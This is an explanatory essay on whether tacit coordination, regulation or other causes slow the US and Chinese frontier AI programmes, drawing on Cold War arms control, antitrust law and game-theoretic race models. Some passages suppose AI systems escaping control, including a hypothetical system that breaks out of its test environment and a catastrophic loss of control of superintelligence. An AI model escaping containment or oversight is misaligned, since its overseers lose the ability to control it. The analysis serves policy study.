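# Whether tacit coordination or regulation restrains the American and Chinese AI programmes

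## What tacit coordination means and how to tell it from other causes of restraint

Companies in the United States and China build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic compete with one another and with Chinese developers, which work under the oversight of the party-state (the Communist Party and the government it directs). *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes an accelerating race to build the most powerful systems first. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to open a "super intelligence" dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but neither the dialogue nor any treaty between them limits how fast either side may go.

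Some developers have slowed down. OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). In November, Anthropic postponed training its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). It is not obvious why a company in a close contest would delay training. Each side may be holding back because it expects the other to, or the law may require it. A shortage of chips or a company's worry about its own product could also explain the delay. These causes look much alike from outside, because an observer sees only that a model arrived later than it might have.

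Tacit coordination attracts attention because restraint by one side alone is risky. Gan (2026) models a pause in AI development mathematically in *Agreements Have a Clock* and finds that a government that restrains only its own industry is exposed to foreign progress, while restraint on both sides can benefit each of them. Even then, each side in the model still has an incentive to advance in secret.

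### Basic terms

A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest yet reached. Developers produce one through a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model to a large body of data. The first stage, pretraining, gives the model its basic abilities and takes the most time and money (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026). Compute means the chips and running time that a developer uses to train and operate its models. Training produces a set of numbers called the model's weights. If the developer publishes them, the model has open weights, and anyone can download, alter and run it. Export controls are a state's rules on what sellers may ship abroad. The most important here are American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China.

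A national programme is a country's frontier developers together with the state that funds, supplies or oversees them. The phrase suggests more unity than exists, at least in the United States, where a company can pause without the government's permission. But foreign observers may not distinguish between a company and its government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese military writers who treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private developer, as an extension of American state power.

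Restraint means developing more slowly, or less, than one could and otherwise would. Racing means developing faster, or with less care, because a rival might get there first. Regulation means rules that a state imposes on developers and can enforce.

### Limits without an agreement

The idea that enemies can limit an arms race without signing anything comes from the Cold War. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), first printed in 1960, took as its main example the halt in American and Soviet nuclear testing at the time. The two countries had no formal agreement and neither could inspect the other. Thomas Schelling, then an economist at Harvard, thought that both had probably kept to the halt, except perhaps for tests that were easy to disguise. He doubted that public opinion could wholly explain it. Each side was giving up better weapons, but it could see the other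 doing the same and would probably resume testing if the other did. He thought the expectation that the other side would respond in kind was the main sanction behind any arms-control agreement, signed or unsigned.

In the mechanism Schelling described, one side makes a proposal by acting. It does something, or stops doing it, and continues for as long as the other side responds in kind. This doesn't depend on trust, and Schelling even suspected that the two governments would understand each other better if they admitted how little they trusted one another. He saw similar limits already in place. Bombers on patrol stayed behind certain lines, and neither side jammed the other's military communications. He also expected both sides to avoid nuclear weapons in a small war, although officials on both sides denied that any such limit could hold.

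In this model, tacit coordination means that each side holds back because it expects the other to, and adjusts to what the other does, without an agreement. The attempt to reach this outcome is called tacit bargaining, which means trying to change a rival's behaviour through one's own actions instead of negotiation. Downs and Rocke, in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, an article first printed in 1987, distinguish it from coercion because the result depends on some voluntary conduct by both sides. They also note that states rarely rely on actions alone or on words alone. Reciprocal unilateral measures, which are matching limits that each side announces for itself, fall between silence and a treaty. A paper from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think-tank, recommends using such measures more widely for nuclear weapons now that treaties have become hard to ratify.

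Schelling argued that tacit coordination requires an obvious limit, one of kind rather than degree. Two rivals can both arrive at "no nuclear tests" without discussing it, but they are unlikely to arrive separately at the same permitted yields and altitudes, or to recognise each other's different choices as equivalent. The purpose of the restraint also has to be plain. Schelling imagined the United States shifting its forces towards missile submarines, which have less need to fire quickly in a crisis, on condition that Moscow made a similar shift. Moscow might notice the submarines but miss both the motive and the condition.

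Information about the other side also matters. Schelling imagined two sides that each felt safe as long as the other had fewer than twice as many missiles as it had. If both knew the true numbers, they could stop at a modest level, but a side that had to guess might build without end.

AI development fits these conditions badly. The understandings Schelling could list concerned what the two powers did with their weapons more than what they possessed, and slower AI development would limit what they possess. AI development also has no natural line at which rivals could stop. *The Closing Window* (2026), a proposal for international limits on AI, bases its limits on thresholds of training compute, and Schelling thought rivals would struggle to find quantitative lines of this kind without talking. A complete halt to large training runs would be easier to recognise, if the other side could observe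 it.

Jerome Wiesner, a scientist who advised the American president, did not share Schelling's hopes. In the foreword to *Arms Control*, the journal issue that carried Schelling's essay, Wiesner (1960) described each superpower as running "an arms race with itself", since the other soon matched every advance and so created the need for the next. He did not believe that the Western allies could safely stop this through unilateral action, and he wanted the nations to negotiate agreements.

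### What does not count

Unlike tacit coordination, an explicit agreement requires the parties to tell each other what they will do, though they need not write it down. For example, according to the American treasury secretary, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned it.

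Regulation works through a state's power over its own developers, and it can slow them whatever the rival does. It can also overlap with tacit coordination. A government might pass a strict rule because it expects the other government to pass one, and then the companies would be obeying the law while the states coordinated tacitly. The cause of restraint may therefore differ between companies and states.

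Parallel behaviour, in which two parties do the same thing for similar reasons but without regard to each other, is the hardest cause of restraint to tell from tacit coordination. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, see an example in the 2024 joint statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two sides negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but on this reading each already thought the restraint wise, and neither made its policy depend on the other's. Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think-tank, expects something similar for AI rules. He remarks in the press article *MAD problem* that two countries that read the same technical papers may both respond sensibly.

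American courts have for decades had to distinguish tacit coordination from other causes of matching prices. Suppose two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road raise their prices on the same morning. The posted prices would be the same under any of three explanations. Their wholesaler may have raised its own price overnight, one owner may have gone first, ready to cut the price again by noon if the other did not follow, or the two owners may have talked on the telephone.

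In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), a cinema outside central Baltimore complained that the big film distributors had all refused to supply it with new films. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for the distributors because parallel conduct did not by itself prove an agreement, and the distributors had business reasons for preferring the downtown cinemas. In *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), the Court required evidence that tends to exclude the possibility of independent action. Lawyers call such evidence "plus factors". A typical one is conduct that would have hurt a firm unless its competitors did the same.

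The comparison is limited because courts in these cases look for an agreement, and firms that only watch and match each other's prices have not made one. Economists call this matching tacit collusion, and American law does not treat it as a conspiracy. Tacit coordination between countries resembles this lawful matching, so establishing it does not require proof of a secret deal. But as in the court cases, similar conduct is only a starting point, and further evidence has to show that each side's choice depends on the other's.

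### Five explanations and what each predicts

| Explanation | What slows the developer | What one should observe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit coordination | The expectation that the rival will hold back too | Restraint that is costly, visible to the rival, conditional on the rival's restraint, and withdrawn when the rival defects | The developer keeps to its limit while the rival speeds ahead, or hides the limit from the rival |
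| Domestic regulation | A rule or order from its own state | The slowdown starts with the rule, affects the developers and activities that the rule covers, and ends with it | The slowdown came before the rule, or developers outside the rule slowed just as much |
| Scarce resources | Too few chips, or too little power or money | The developer uses all the compute it can get and speeds up when supply improves | Chips stand idle, or the developer moves them to other work |
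| Different aims | A goal other than the highest capability | Slow progress at the frontier beside fast progress elsewhere, with little reaction to the rival's pauses | The developer spends heavily on reaching the frontier |
| Own caution | Worry about its own system | The slowdown follows a test, an accident or a new internal standard, and ends when the safeguards are ready | The developer resumes with the problem unsolved because a rival has moved |

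A developer can be slow without restraining itself, either because it lacks the chips to go faster or because it has other aims. Both explanations may apply to China. Sheehan writes that Chinese researchers have far less compute because of American export controls, and a JPMorganChase report describes China's strategy as increasingly centred on deployment while the American one stays concentrated at the frontier. If export controls slow a Chinese developer, the United States has imposed the delay, which in Downs and Rocke's terms is closer to coercion than to bargaining.

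The table includes cost because a gesture that sacrifices little carries little information. Patell and Guest give troop mobilisation as an example of a costly signal. Because mobilising is expensive, a government that does it in a crisis shows that it is willing to pay for the outcome it wants. A developer that stops a training run it had already meant to cancel shows its rival nothing. But cost alone does not distinguish tacit coordination from caution, which can also be costly. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as writing of "costly delays", for which he gave safety and security as the reason. Distinguishing the two therefore depends largely on whether the restraint is conditional.

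### Two firms pause in the same month

Suppose a laboratory publishes a report on an AI system that broke out of its test environment, and within a month an American and a Chinese developer each halt their largest training run.

The timing alone does not show why the firms stopped. It is equally consistent with tacit coordination and with caution, since both firms read the same report and may have found the same weakness in their own systems. Regulators in both capitals may also have read the report and called the firms. Or the Chinese firm might have been about to run short of chips and used the report as a face-saving reason to stop.

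Details of the pauses can help identify their cause. An official order, or a halt by every developer in one country on the same day, would point to regulation. If the Chinese firm moved its chips to another large project, a chip shortage becomes a less likely explanation and a difference in aims a more likely one. A halt that one firm kept secret could hardly have been a message to the other.

The best evidence comes when one firm changes course. Downs and Rocke simulated arms races in which a state might either copy its rival's last change in armament or repeat its own last change regardless. While both sides move at the same steady pace, the two rules produce identical numbers, so an observer cannot tell which rule a state is following. In their simulation, a cautious state compares the rival's latest move with its own move one turn earlier, because a rival that reciprocates will have copied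 that earlier move. In the imagined case, suppose the American firm restarts after eight weeks. If the Chinese firm waits until it has repaired its test environment, caution explains its pause. If it restarts the next day with the repair half done, its restraint depended on the American firm's.

Tacit coordination requires each firm's restraint to depend on the other's. If a Chinese firm paused and restarted in response to an American firm, that would show dependence in only one direction, because the American firm may have acted for reasons of its own.

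The firms' nationality also matters, because two American companies could pass every test in the table without showing whether there is restraint between the two countries. American companies are one another's nearest competitors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that they are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. An American company that adjusts its pace to a competitor is therefore likely to be responding to another American company.

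### Slower than what?

All of this assumes that there is some restraint to explain. Restraint is the gap between what a developer does and what it would otherwise have done, and nobody can observe the latter. Downs and Rocke could assume it. Their simulated states begin at the rate of build-up that is best for each of them whatever the other does, so any cooperative cut can be measured against a known baseline. AI has no such baseline. Last year's speed is a poor substitute, because a developer can evidently hold back and accelerate in the same season. A few weeks before Anthropic announced its delay, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The announced length of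 a pause does not measure restraint either. Amodei acknowledged that smaller research continued during the delay and would recover part of the lost time, as UA.News reports.

Several causes may also act at once, and one can hide another. For example, a Chinese developer might have too few chips for a larger training run, face a mandatory test before release, and have engineers who are nervous about the model. Removing the test might not change the pace, because the developer would still lack chips, but the same test could slow a developer that had enough. Similarly, while a shortage prevents a government from racing, observers cannot tell whether it would hold back if it could race. The most useful evidence therefore comes from times when one cause changes and the others do not, such as when a rule lapses, a shipment of chips arrives, or a rival ends its pause.

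The claim that the two countries are racing also needs a baseline, which is how fast each would develop AI without the other. An American company may develop quickly because customers pay for better models, and it might go just as fast if China had no AI industry. Fast development counts as racing only if fear of the rival makes it faster or less careful. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law article, argues that the language of an arms race leads governments to delay or weaken concrete rules while they profess support for responsible AI. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, sees many features of a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself leave every state less safe. Both accounts make racing plausible, but neither measures the baseline.

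### Who defends the idea

No one seems to have argued, at least in English, that tacit coordination already restrains the American and Chinese programmes. The closest support is historical. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) points to many cases of successful tacit cooperation between states, but calls arms control the exception when nations compete to develop weapons.

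Most writers on the two countries treat mutual restraint as something still to build. According to *The Closing Window*, it depends on enough trust to agree on verification. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think-tank, has urged the two governments to begin explicit talks on moderating the speed of development. An essay in China Books Review's *Before parity* comes closer to Schelling. It proposes a period for defenders to catch up after a new model passes a defined capability threshold, with Beijing promising the same restraint in case one of its models overtakes America's. This commitment would be reciprocal but explicit, and the author was recommending it for a summit. Patell and Guest use "restraint" differently, to mean an American commitment not to threaten other countries' survival with powerful AI if the United States acquires it.

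Others recommend restraint that does not depend on the rival. Sheehan calls this "AI safety in parallel". Each country reduces the risks because its own security requires it, regardless of what the other does. MacCarthy and Schonander adopt the idea and infer that neither side would restrain its development only because the other had agreed to. If the two governments followed this advice, both might slow down in the same year without any tacit coordination.

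The thesis could be true even though it has no defender. Tacit coordination produces no document to cite, and those who take part may deny it, as officials did with the nuclear limit that Schelling described. Because the claim is consistent with both official denial and official silence, it needs support from conduct, above all from what each side does after the other speeds up or slows down.

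## Models of a single race between two countries

If racing is a government's best choice whatever its rival does, expecting the rival to hold back gives it no reason to do the same. Tacit coordination would then be impossible, and any restraint would need another cause. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help determine when racing is the best choice. A modeller lists the actions open to each side, assigns each side a number (its payoff) for every combination of actions, and looks for Nash equilibria, which are combinations in which neither side would gain by changing only its own action.

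The simplest models treat AI development as a single race in which two countries each choose once, without first seeing the other's choice. These models capture only part of tacit coordination, because there is no later round in which a country could punish the other for cheating or adjust to what it did.

### A worked example

Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to race towards a powerful new AI system. The system is worth 10 to a country that has it to itself. If both countries hold back, they develop it slowly and safely and get 5 each. If only one races, it gets the system to itself. Racing can end in a catastrophe, for instance because the builders lose control of the system. In a catastrophe, neither country benefits from the system and each loses 90, even if it held back. The probability of a catastrophe is p if one country races and q if both do.

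The table gives the average payoff to one country. The game is symmetrical, so the same numbers apply to its rival.

| This country | Its rival | Average payoff | If p = 2%, q = 3% | If p = 10%, q = 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Races | Holds back | 10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p | 8 | 0 |
| Holds back | Races | −90p | −1.8 | −9 |
| Races | Races | 5(1 − q) − 90q = 5 − 95q | 2.15 | −6.4 |

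A country that expects its rival to hold back can expect 5 if it holds back too and 10 − 100p if it races, so it does better by racing only when p is below 5%.

At the lower risk, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 8 instead of 5 if the rival holds back, and 2.15 instead of −1.8 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2.15, although each would get 5 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a government that was certain of its rival's restraint would still gain 3 by racing.

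At the higher risk, a country whose rival holds back gets 5 if it also holds back and 0 if it races, so it does better to hold back. But if the rival races, the country gets −9 by holding back and −6.4 by racing. The rival's racing has already created the danger, and by joining in the country adds two percentage points to it in return for half the prize. Each country does best by doing what the other does, so "both hold back" and "both race" are equilibria. This is called a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a rabbit alone.

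If the race happens only once, tacit coordination is possible in this example only at the higher risk, and even there it is not assured. Suppose a leader thinks the rival will hold back with probability r. Holding back has an average payoff of 5r − 9(1 − r), and racing has an average payoff of −6.4(1 − r), so holding back is better once r exceeds about 34%.

The probabilities in the table represent leaders' beliefs, which may differ from the true risk. If Washington believes the higher probabilities and Beijing the lower ones, Beijing races whatever Washington does. If Washington knows this, it races too, because −6.4 is better than −9. Tacit coordination therefore requires both governments to be worried and each to think it likely enough that the other is worried too.

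Tacit coordination also has no role when fear is strong enough. If p stays at 10% and q rises above about 15%, holding back becomes the better choice even against a rival that races. Each country would then hold back out of caution, whatever the other did.

Much also depends on the assumed share of the prize that each country gets when both hold back. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, uses a similar game in which both countries get nothing if neither builds the system. With a catastrophe nine times as bad as victory is good, the same ratio as above, the game becomes a stag hunt at a risk of 10% instead of 5%. If the catastrophe were 99 times as bad, it would do so at 1%. The essay also points out that if victory is worth more than defeat costs, both countries may prefer racing together to pausing together when the risk is very low. The lower-risk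 column turns into this game, called deadlock, if the payoff for mutual restraint drops from 5 to 0, because the 2.15 for mutual racing is then higher. Governments in a deadlock would race even if they trusted each other completely. A slowdown that only delays the prize is therefore easier to coordinate on than a ban that gives it up.

### Trading safety for speed

Real developers can also race more or less carefully. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team is randomly assigned a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (no risk). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus a number that the paper calls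 enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team therefore considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two such enemies know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.4. If the follower abandons all precautions, the leader can stay in front only by cutting its own safety to 0.4. The leader still wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it could have kept every precaution.

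More knowledge usually makes the race more dangerous. Take two teams at full enmity, with capabilities that range from 0 to 2. According to the paper's formulas, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if both teams know both. A team that knows neither capability expects to win half the time, so cutting its safety by one percentage point would add half a point to the chance that it causes a disaster. The cut would also add only half a point to its chance of winning, so the team has no reason to make it. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close has to reduce safety to stay ahead.

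However, making every team's capability public reduces the risk when enmity is low and capability matters little. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when all capabilities are public. The risk is still lowest, at 50%, when no team knows even its own capability.

This is compatible with Schelling's view that two sides that knew each other's true missile numbers could stop at a modest level, because the two arguments concern different information. Schelling's rivals learn whether the other side is still building, whereas these teams learn how capable the other side is. An American developer might therefore become less careful if it learned that a Chinese model had nearly caught up, but more careful if it learned that a Chinese developer had halted its training.

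Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the dangerous equilibrium in small steps, each lowering its safety in response to the others. Like tacit coordination, this is mutual adjustment without an agreement, but it reduces restraint.

The model's main weakness for this subject is its scale of payoffs. A disaster can never be worse than defeat by a hated rival, so the model cannot represent a government that would much rather lose to its rival than risk extinction. Teams also cannot stay out of the race. They can choose only how careless to be, so the model has no equivalent of the stag hunt in the worked example.

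*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) applies a similar trade-off to states that adopt a dangerous military technology. It adds decisiveness, which is how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Learning about a rival can make states compete less if they discover that they are far apart, or more if they discover that they are close. Information is therefore less clearly harmful than *Racing to the Precipice* suggests.

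If this is right, the value of an American lead of some months depends on how decisive the race is. In a decisive race, a few months could decide the winner and would be worth a great deal of risk. The lead is worth less if AI spreads slowly through the economy and both countries end up with similar systems. The model assumes that the technology is military and that one country wins, and it's doubtful that AI as a whole fits those assumptions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that scholars tend not to class AI competition as an arms race, mainly because AI has so many uses besides weapons.

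*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Stafford and colleagues, models when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. The laggard is not always the reckless one in this model. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard deploys the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. According to Hatz, the paper also shows that spending on safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages states to deploy less mature systems sooner.

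### When the danger changes the game

Several recent papers examine whether the race between the United States and China is a prisoner's dilemma. Most concern either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most tasks, or superintelligence, which would far exceed human thinking.

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the American research organisation RAND, models a race in which each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with fewer precautions. In the model, exactly one country builds AGI. That country gets A, and the other gets a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to build it. If only one accelerates, the other builds it with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose an amount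 c because of the added risk.

If its rival keeps to the baseline pace, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the game is a prisoner's dilemma if this is greater than c. Suppose the value of coming first (A) is 10, the value of coming second (B) is 2, and the slower country's chance of being first (x) is 0.25. The gain is then 0.25 × 8, or 2. Both countries accelerate if c is below 2. If c is above 2, the game has two equilibria, as in a stag hunt, and Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game. The report's result therefore depends on these values, despite its title.

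The report's weak point is its assumption that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once a rival accelerates, a country faces the full danger anyway, so it has no reason to hold back alone, however great that danger is. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that later work could change. They also assume that both countries assess the risks and rewards in the same way, which rules out the mismatch between a worried Washington and a sceptical Beijing.

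Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue more firmly that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They accept the assumptions of advocates of an American race to superintelligence, that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that China would then have reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. A system strong enough to defeat a superpower would also threaten its owner's survival if it escaped control, and even a controlled one would give a handful of people overwhelming power inside the United States. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each country would prefer not to build superintelligence if it believed that the other would not.

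In their illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. On the reading that fits their definition, if only one defects, it gets 2 and the country that cooperated gets 0. With these numbers, a country should cooperate if it thinks the chance that its rival will cooperate is greater than one in nine. They argue that a country needs less confidence in its rival's cooperation as the gap between the good and bad equilibria grows, so even imperfect monitoring could support an agreement.

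This last step leaves out what a country loses by holding back alone, which affects the required confidence. That loss is larger if the rival gains a decisive military advantage, which is also the assumption that makes the race so dangerous. Suppose that in the worked example, at the higher risk, the loser of a race without a catastrophe also suffers a harm of 10. Holding back alone then yields −18, and racing together yields −10.8. The game is still a stag hunt, but the confidence a leader needs rises from 34% to 59%.

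Katzke and Futerman use an example to show why a state might knowingly accept a risk of extinction. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than a loss of control, so it builds. This decision depends heavily on a guess about China, since the United States would hold back if it put the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%.

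Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, asked how bad a loss of control would have to be before pausing served a state's own interest. In their model, a country that pauses cannot cause a catastrophe, while a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing one. They based this figure on surveys of AI researchers. They set the value of a safe victory at 1 and measured the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale.

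In a race between two equally capable countries, where the loser gets nothing and a small advantage greatly improves the chance of winning, the paper's formulas imply that a mutual pause becomes stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Above about 8.9 times, a country should pause even if its rival races. Between these values the game is a stag hunt, in which each country should pause only if it expects the other to. If the loser still keeps 30% of the benefit, the lower threshold falls to about 0.8. It falls by a similar amount if the winner is harder to predict.

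A gap in capability changes these results. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice. The laggard will join a mutual pause only if a catastrophe is at least 3.6 times as bad as victory is good. If a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". On these assumptions, a large American lead would make it easier for the United States to pause and harder for China. The American pause would not count as tacit coordination, because it would not depend on Chinese restraint.

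In this paper's model, a country that pauses can still win the race. If both pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely, and a pausing country beats an equally capable racing one about 18% of the time. The modelled pause is therefore closer to careful development than to the moratorium in the paper's title, and it understates how much a country would give up by actually halting.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and cite open letters, American opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments set up from 2023. These show growing concern, but they are weak evidence of the odds that leaders in Washington or Beijing have in mind. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

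Risk also affects the result in another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root (2026) finds that cooperation could become possible once the model includes dangers that accumulate, such as misuse and proliferation.

### A stag hunt without numbers

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also arrive at the stag hunt, but they start from the kind of good that AI is. In their account, a race is a contest for something that only one side can enjoy and that neither can easily keep from the other. AI models are the reverse, because OpenAI can shut out Chinese users, but one person's use of a model hardly prevents another's. Anyone can also run the models that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released. Some economists associate such goods with the stag hunt, so Babic and Wong conclude that the two countries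 would gain more by working together than alone.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the type of good. In the worked example, the technology is the same in both columns, and only the difference in risk changes the game. Two countries can also share a model easily and still compete for the military or commercial advantage of having it first, which only one of them can gain. Babic and Wong give no payoffs or probabilities that would settle the matter.

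Their stag, the reward for cooperating, consists of the gains from commercial development and of avoided mistakes, such as an escalation that starts from an exaggerated fear of the other side. Two countries could have both while building frontier models as fast as they can, so their essay is an argument for cooperation but has little bearing on whether either country would slow down.

### Can a country be one player?

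All the models of states described here treat a country as a single decision-maker, which is a large simplification, above all for the United States with its competing companies. The number of players can greatly change the result. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when ignorant teams are at full enmity and have capabilities from 0 to 2, the risk of disaster is zero with two teams and 60% with five. If each company is a separate player, a model of two countries may make restraint look much easier than it is.

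A leader's payoffs may also differ from the country's. Roussel and colleagues note that an American government also plays a domestic game, with a presidential election every four years, and may put short-term advantage before the national interest. A reader of the LessWrong essay raised a more personal motive, which is that superintelligence could arrive soon enough to let a leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. Such a leader might accept a risk that most citizens would refuse.

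Modellers reply that models are meant to simplify. Roussel and colleagues argue that the concentration of chips and talent justifies using two players, and warn that extra detail can make a model opaque and less widely applicable. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that firms and other states matter. They describe their model as "mathematically neutral" and want it to help policymakers separate the dangers of the technology from those that bad incentives create.

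That defence works better for the number of players than for the payoffs, which nobody has measured. In the worked example, suppose China values the prize at 1 instead of 10 because it cares more about putting AI to use than about building the most capable system. America still values it at 10, and the risks are the lower ones, 2% and 3%. America races whatever China does. If America races, China gets −1.8 by holding back and about −2.2 by racing, so it holds back. It would also hold back if America did. The restraint an observer saw in China would therefore come from the two countries' different aims.

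In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they urge the United States not to provoke it into doing so. Abraham and colleagues also mention evidence that the two countries' aims differ, but their model gives both the same payoffs.

Katzke and Futerman have a better answer on payoffs, because they take their assumptions from the advocates of racing without claiming that they are true. They argue that anyone who holds those assumptions should prefer mutual restraint. The RAND report goes further when it suggests that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until countries design ways to coordinate. That follows from the model only if both governments think the advantage of coming first outweighs the shared risk, and the report estimates neither.

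## Models of restraint that lasts: repetition, detection and response

In a prisoner's dilemma that happens only once, a country races even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. If two countries face the same choice month after month, each can make its future restraint depend on what the other does now. A country that starts racing gains at once, but its rival may then race too. Whether this deters it depends on how much it would gain by racing, how soon its rival would notice, and how much the future matters to it.

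### When the future outweighs a head start

Let a country's payoff per period be C when both countries hold back, R when both race, and T (for temptation) when it races while its rival still holds back. In a prisoner's dilemma, T is larger than C and C is larger than R. Suppose each country holds back until it notices the other racing, and races from then on. If the rival takes k periods to notice, a country that races first gets T for k periods and R in every period after that.

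The discount factor, d, is the weight a government gives to a payoff one period away, compared with the same payoff today. It is below 1 if the government is impatient or thinks the contest may end before the next period. A payoff k periods away has weight d^k.

Added up with these weights, lasting restraint is worth C/(1 − d). Breaking out is worth T(1 − d^k)/(1 − d) for the time before the rival notices, plus R·d^k/(1 − d) for the time afterwards. Restraint is at least as good when

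C ≥ T(1 − d^k) + R·d^k,

which is the same as

d^k ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

The numerator is what a country gains per period by racing undetected, and the denominator is how much its payoff falls once the rival races too.

Gan's working paper gives illustrative payoffs of T = 3.2, C = 2.5 and R = 1.0 for a single round, so they serve only as an example in a repeated game. With these payoffs, the fraction (T − C)/(T − R) is 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32.

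| Periods before the rival notices (k) | Lowest discount factor that sustains restraint | Highest chance per period that the contest ends, for a government that is not impatient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 68% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 12 | 0.91 | 9% |

At a discount factor of 0.9, for instance, lasting restraint is worth 25 to a government. Breaking out is worth 12.2 if the rival notices after one period and 25.8 if it notices after twelve, so the government would keep to its restraint in the first case and break out in the second.

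Ordinary impatience is unlikely to prevent restraint. With monthly periods, a government can meet the required discount factor of 0.91 even if it values a payoff a year away at only about a third of the same payoff today. The requirement is harder to meet if leaders think the race will soon be over. When a breach takes a year to notice, restraint fails if they put the chance of the race ending in any given month above 9%, which means they expect it to last less than about 11 more months.

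Detection may well be slow. Hatz reports that critics of comparing AI to nuclear weapons argue that AI is digital and hard to detect. Repetition makes restraint possible but does not make it likely, because if each country expects the other to race in every period, racing remains its best reply.

### A race that somebody can win

The threat to resume racing works only if there is a later period in which to carry it out. Suppose both governments know that the race will end in month 20. Neither can punish a breach after that, so both race in month 20. Restraint in month 19 therefore gains them nothing, so they race then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Uncertainty about the final date prevents this, because there is always some chance of another month.

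A breach may also end the contest. If a country can win before its rival notices, it keeps T permanently and mutual racing never follows. Restraint would then require C to be at least as large as T, which is never true in a prisoner's dilemma, however patient the government is.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to AGI, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. In its nuclear case, a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal with probability π. The attacker loses I by launching the strike and a further D to retaliation if it fails, so striking is worthwhile only when the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With D at 90 and I at 1, the prize must exceed 92 if the strike has an even chance of success, and 820 if the chance is one in ten. A country can therefore deter an attack by making sure that some of its missiles would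 survive.

In the paper's model of AGI, the winner dominates the loser in every domain, so the loser has no equivalent of nuclear missiles that survive a first strike. Waiting does not keep the loser safe either, because it would also suffer the catastrophe if the winner lost control of its system.

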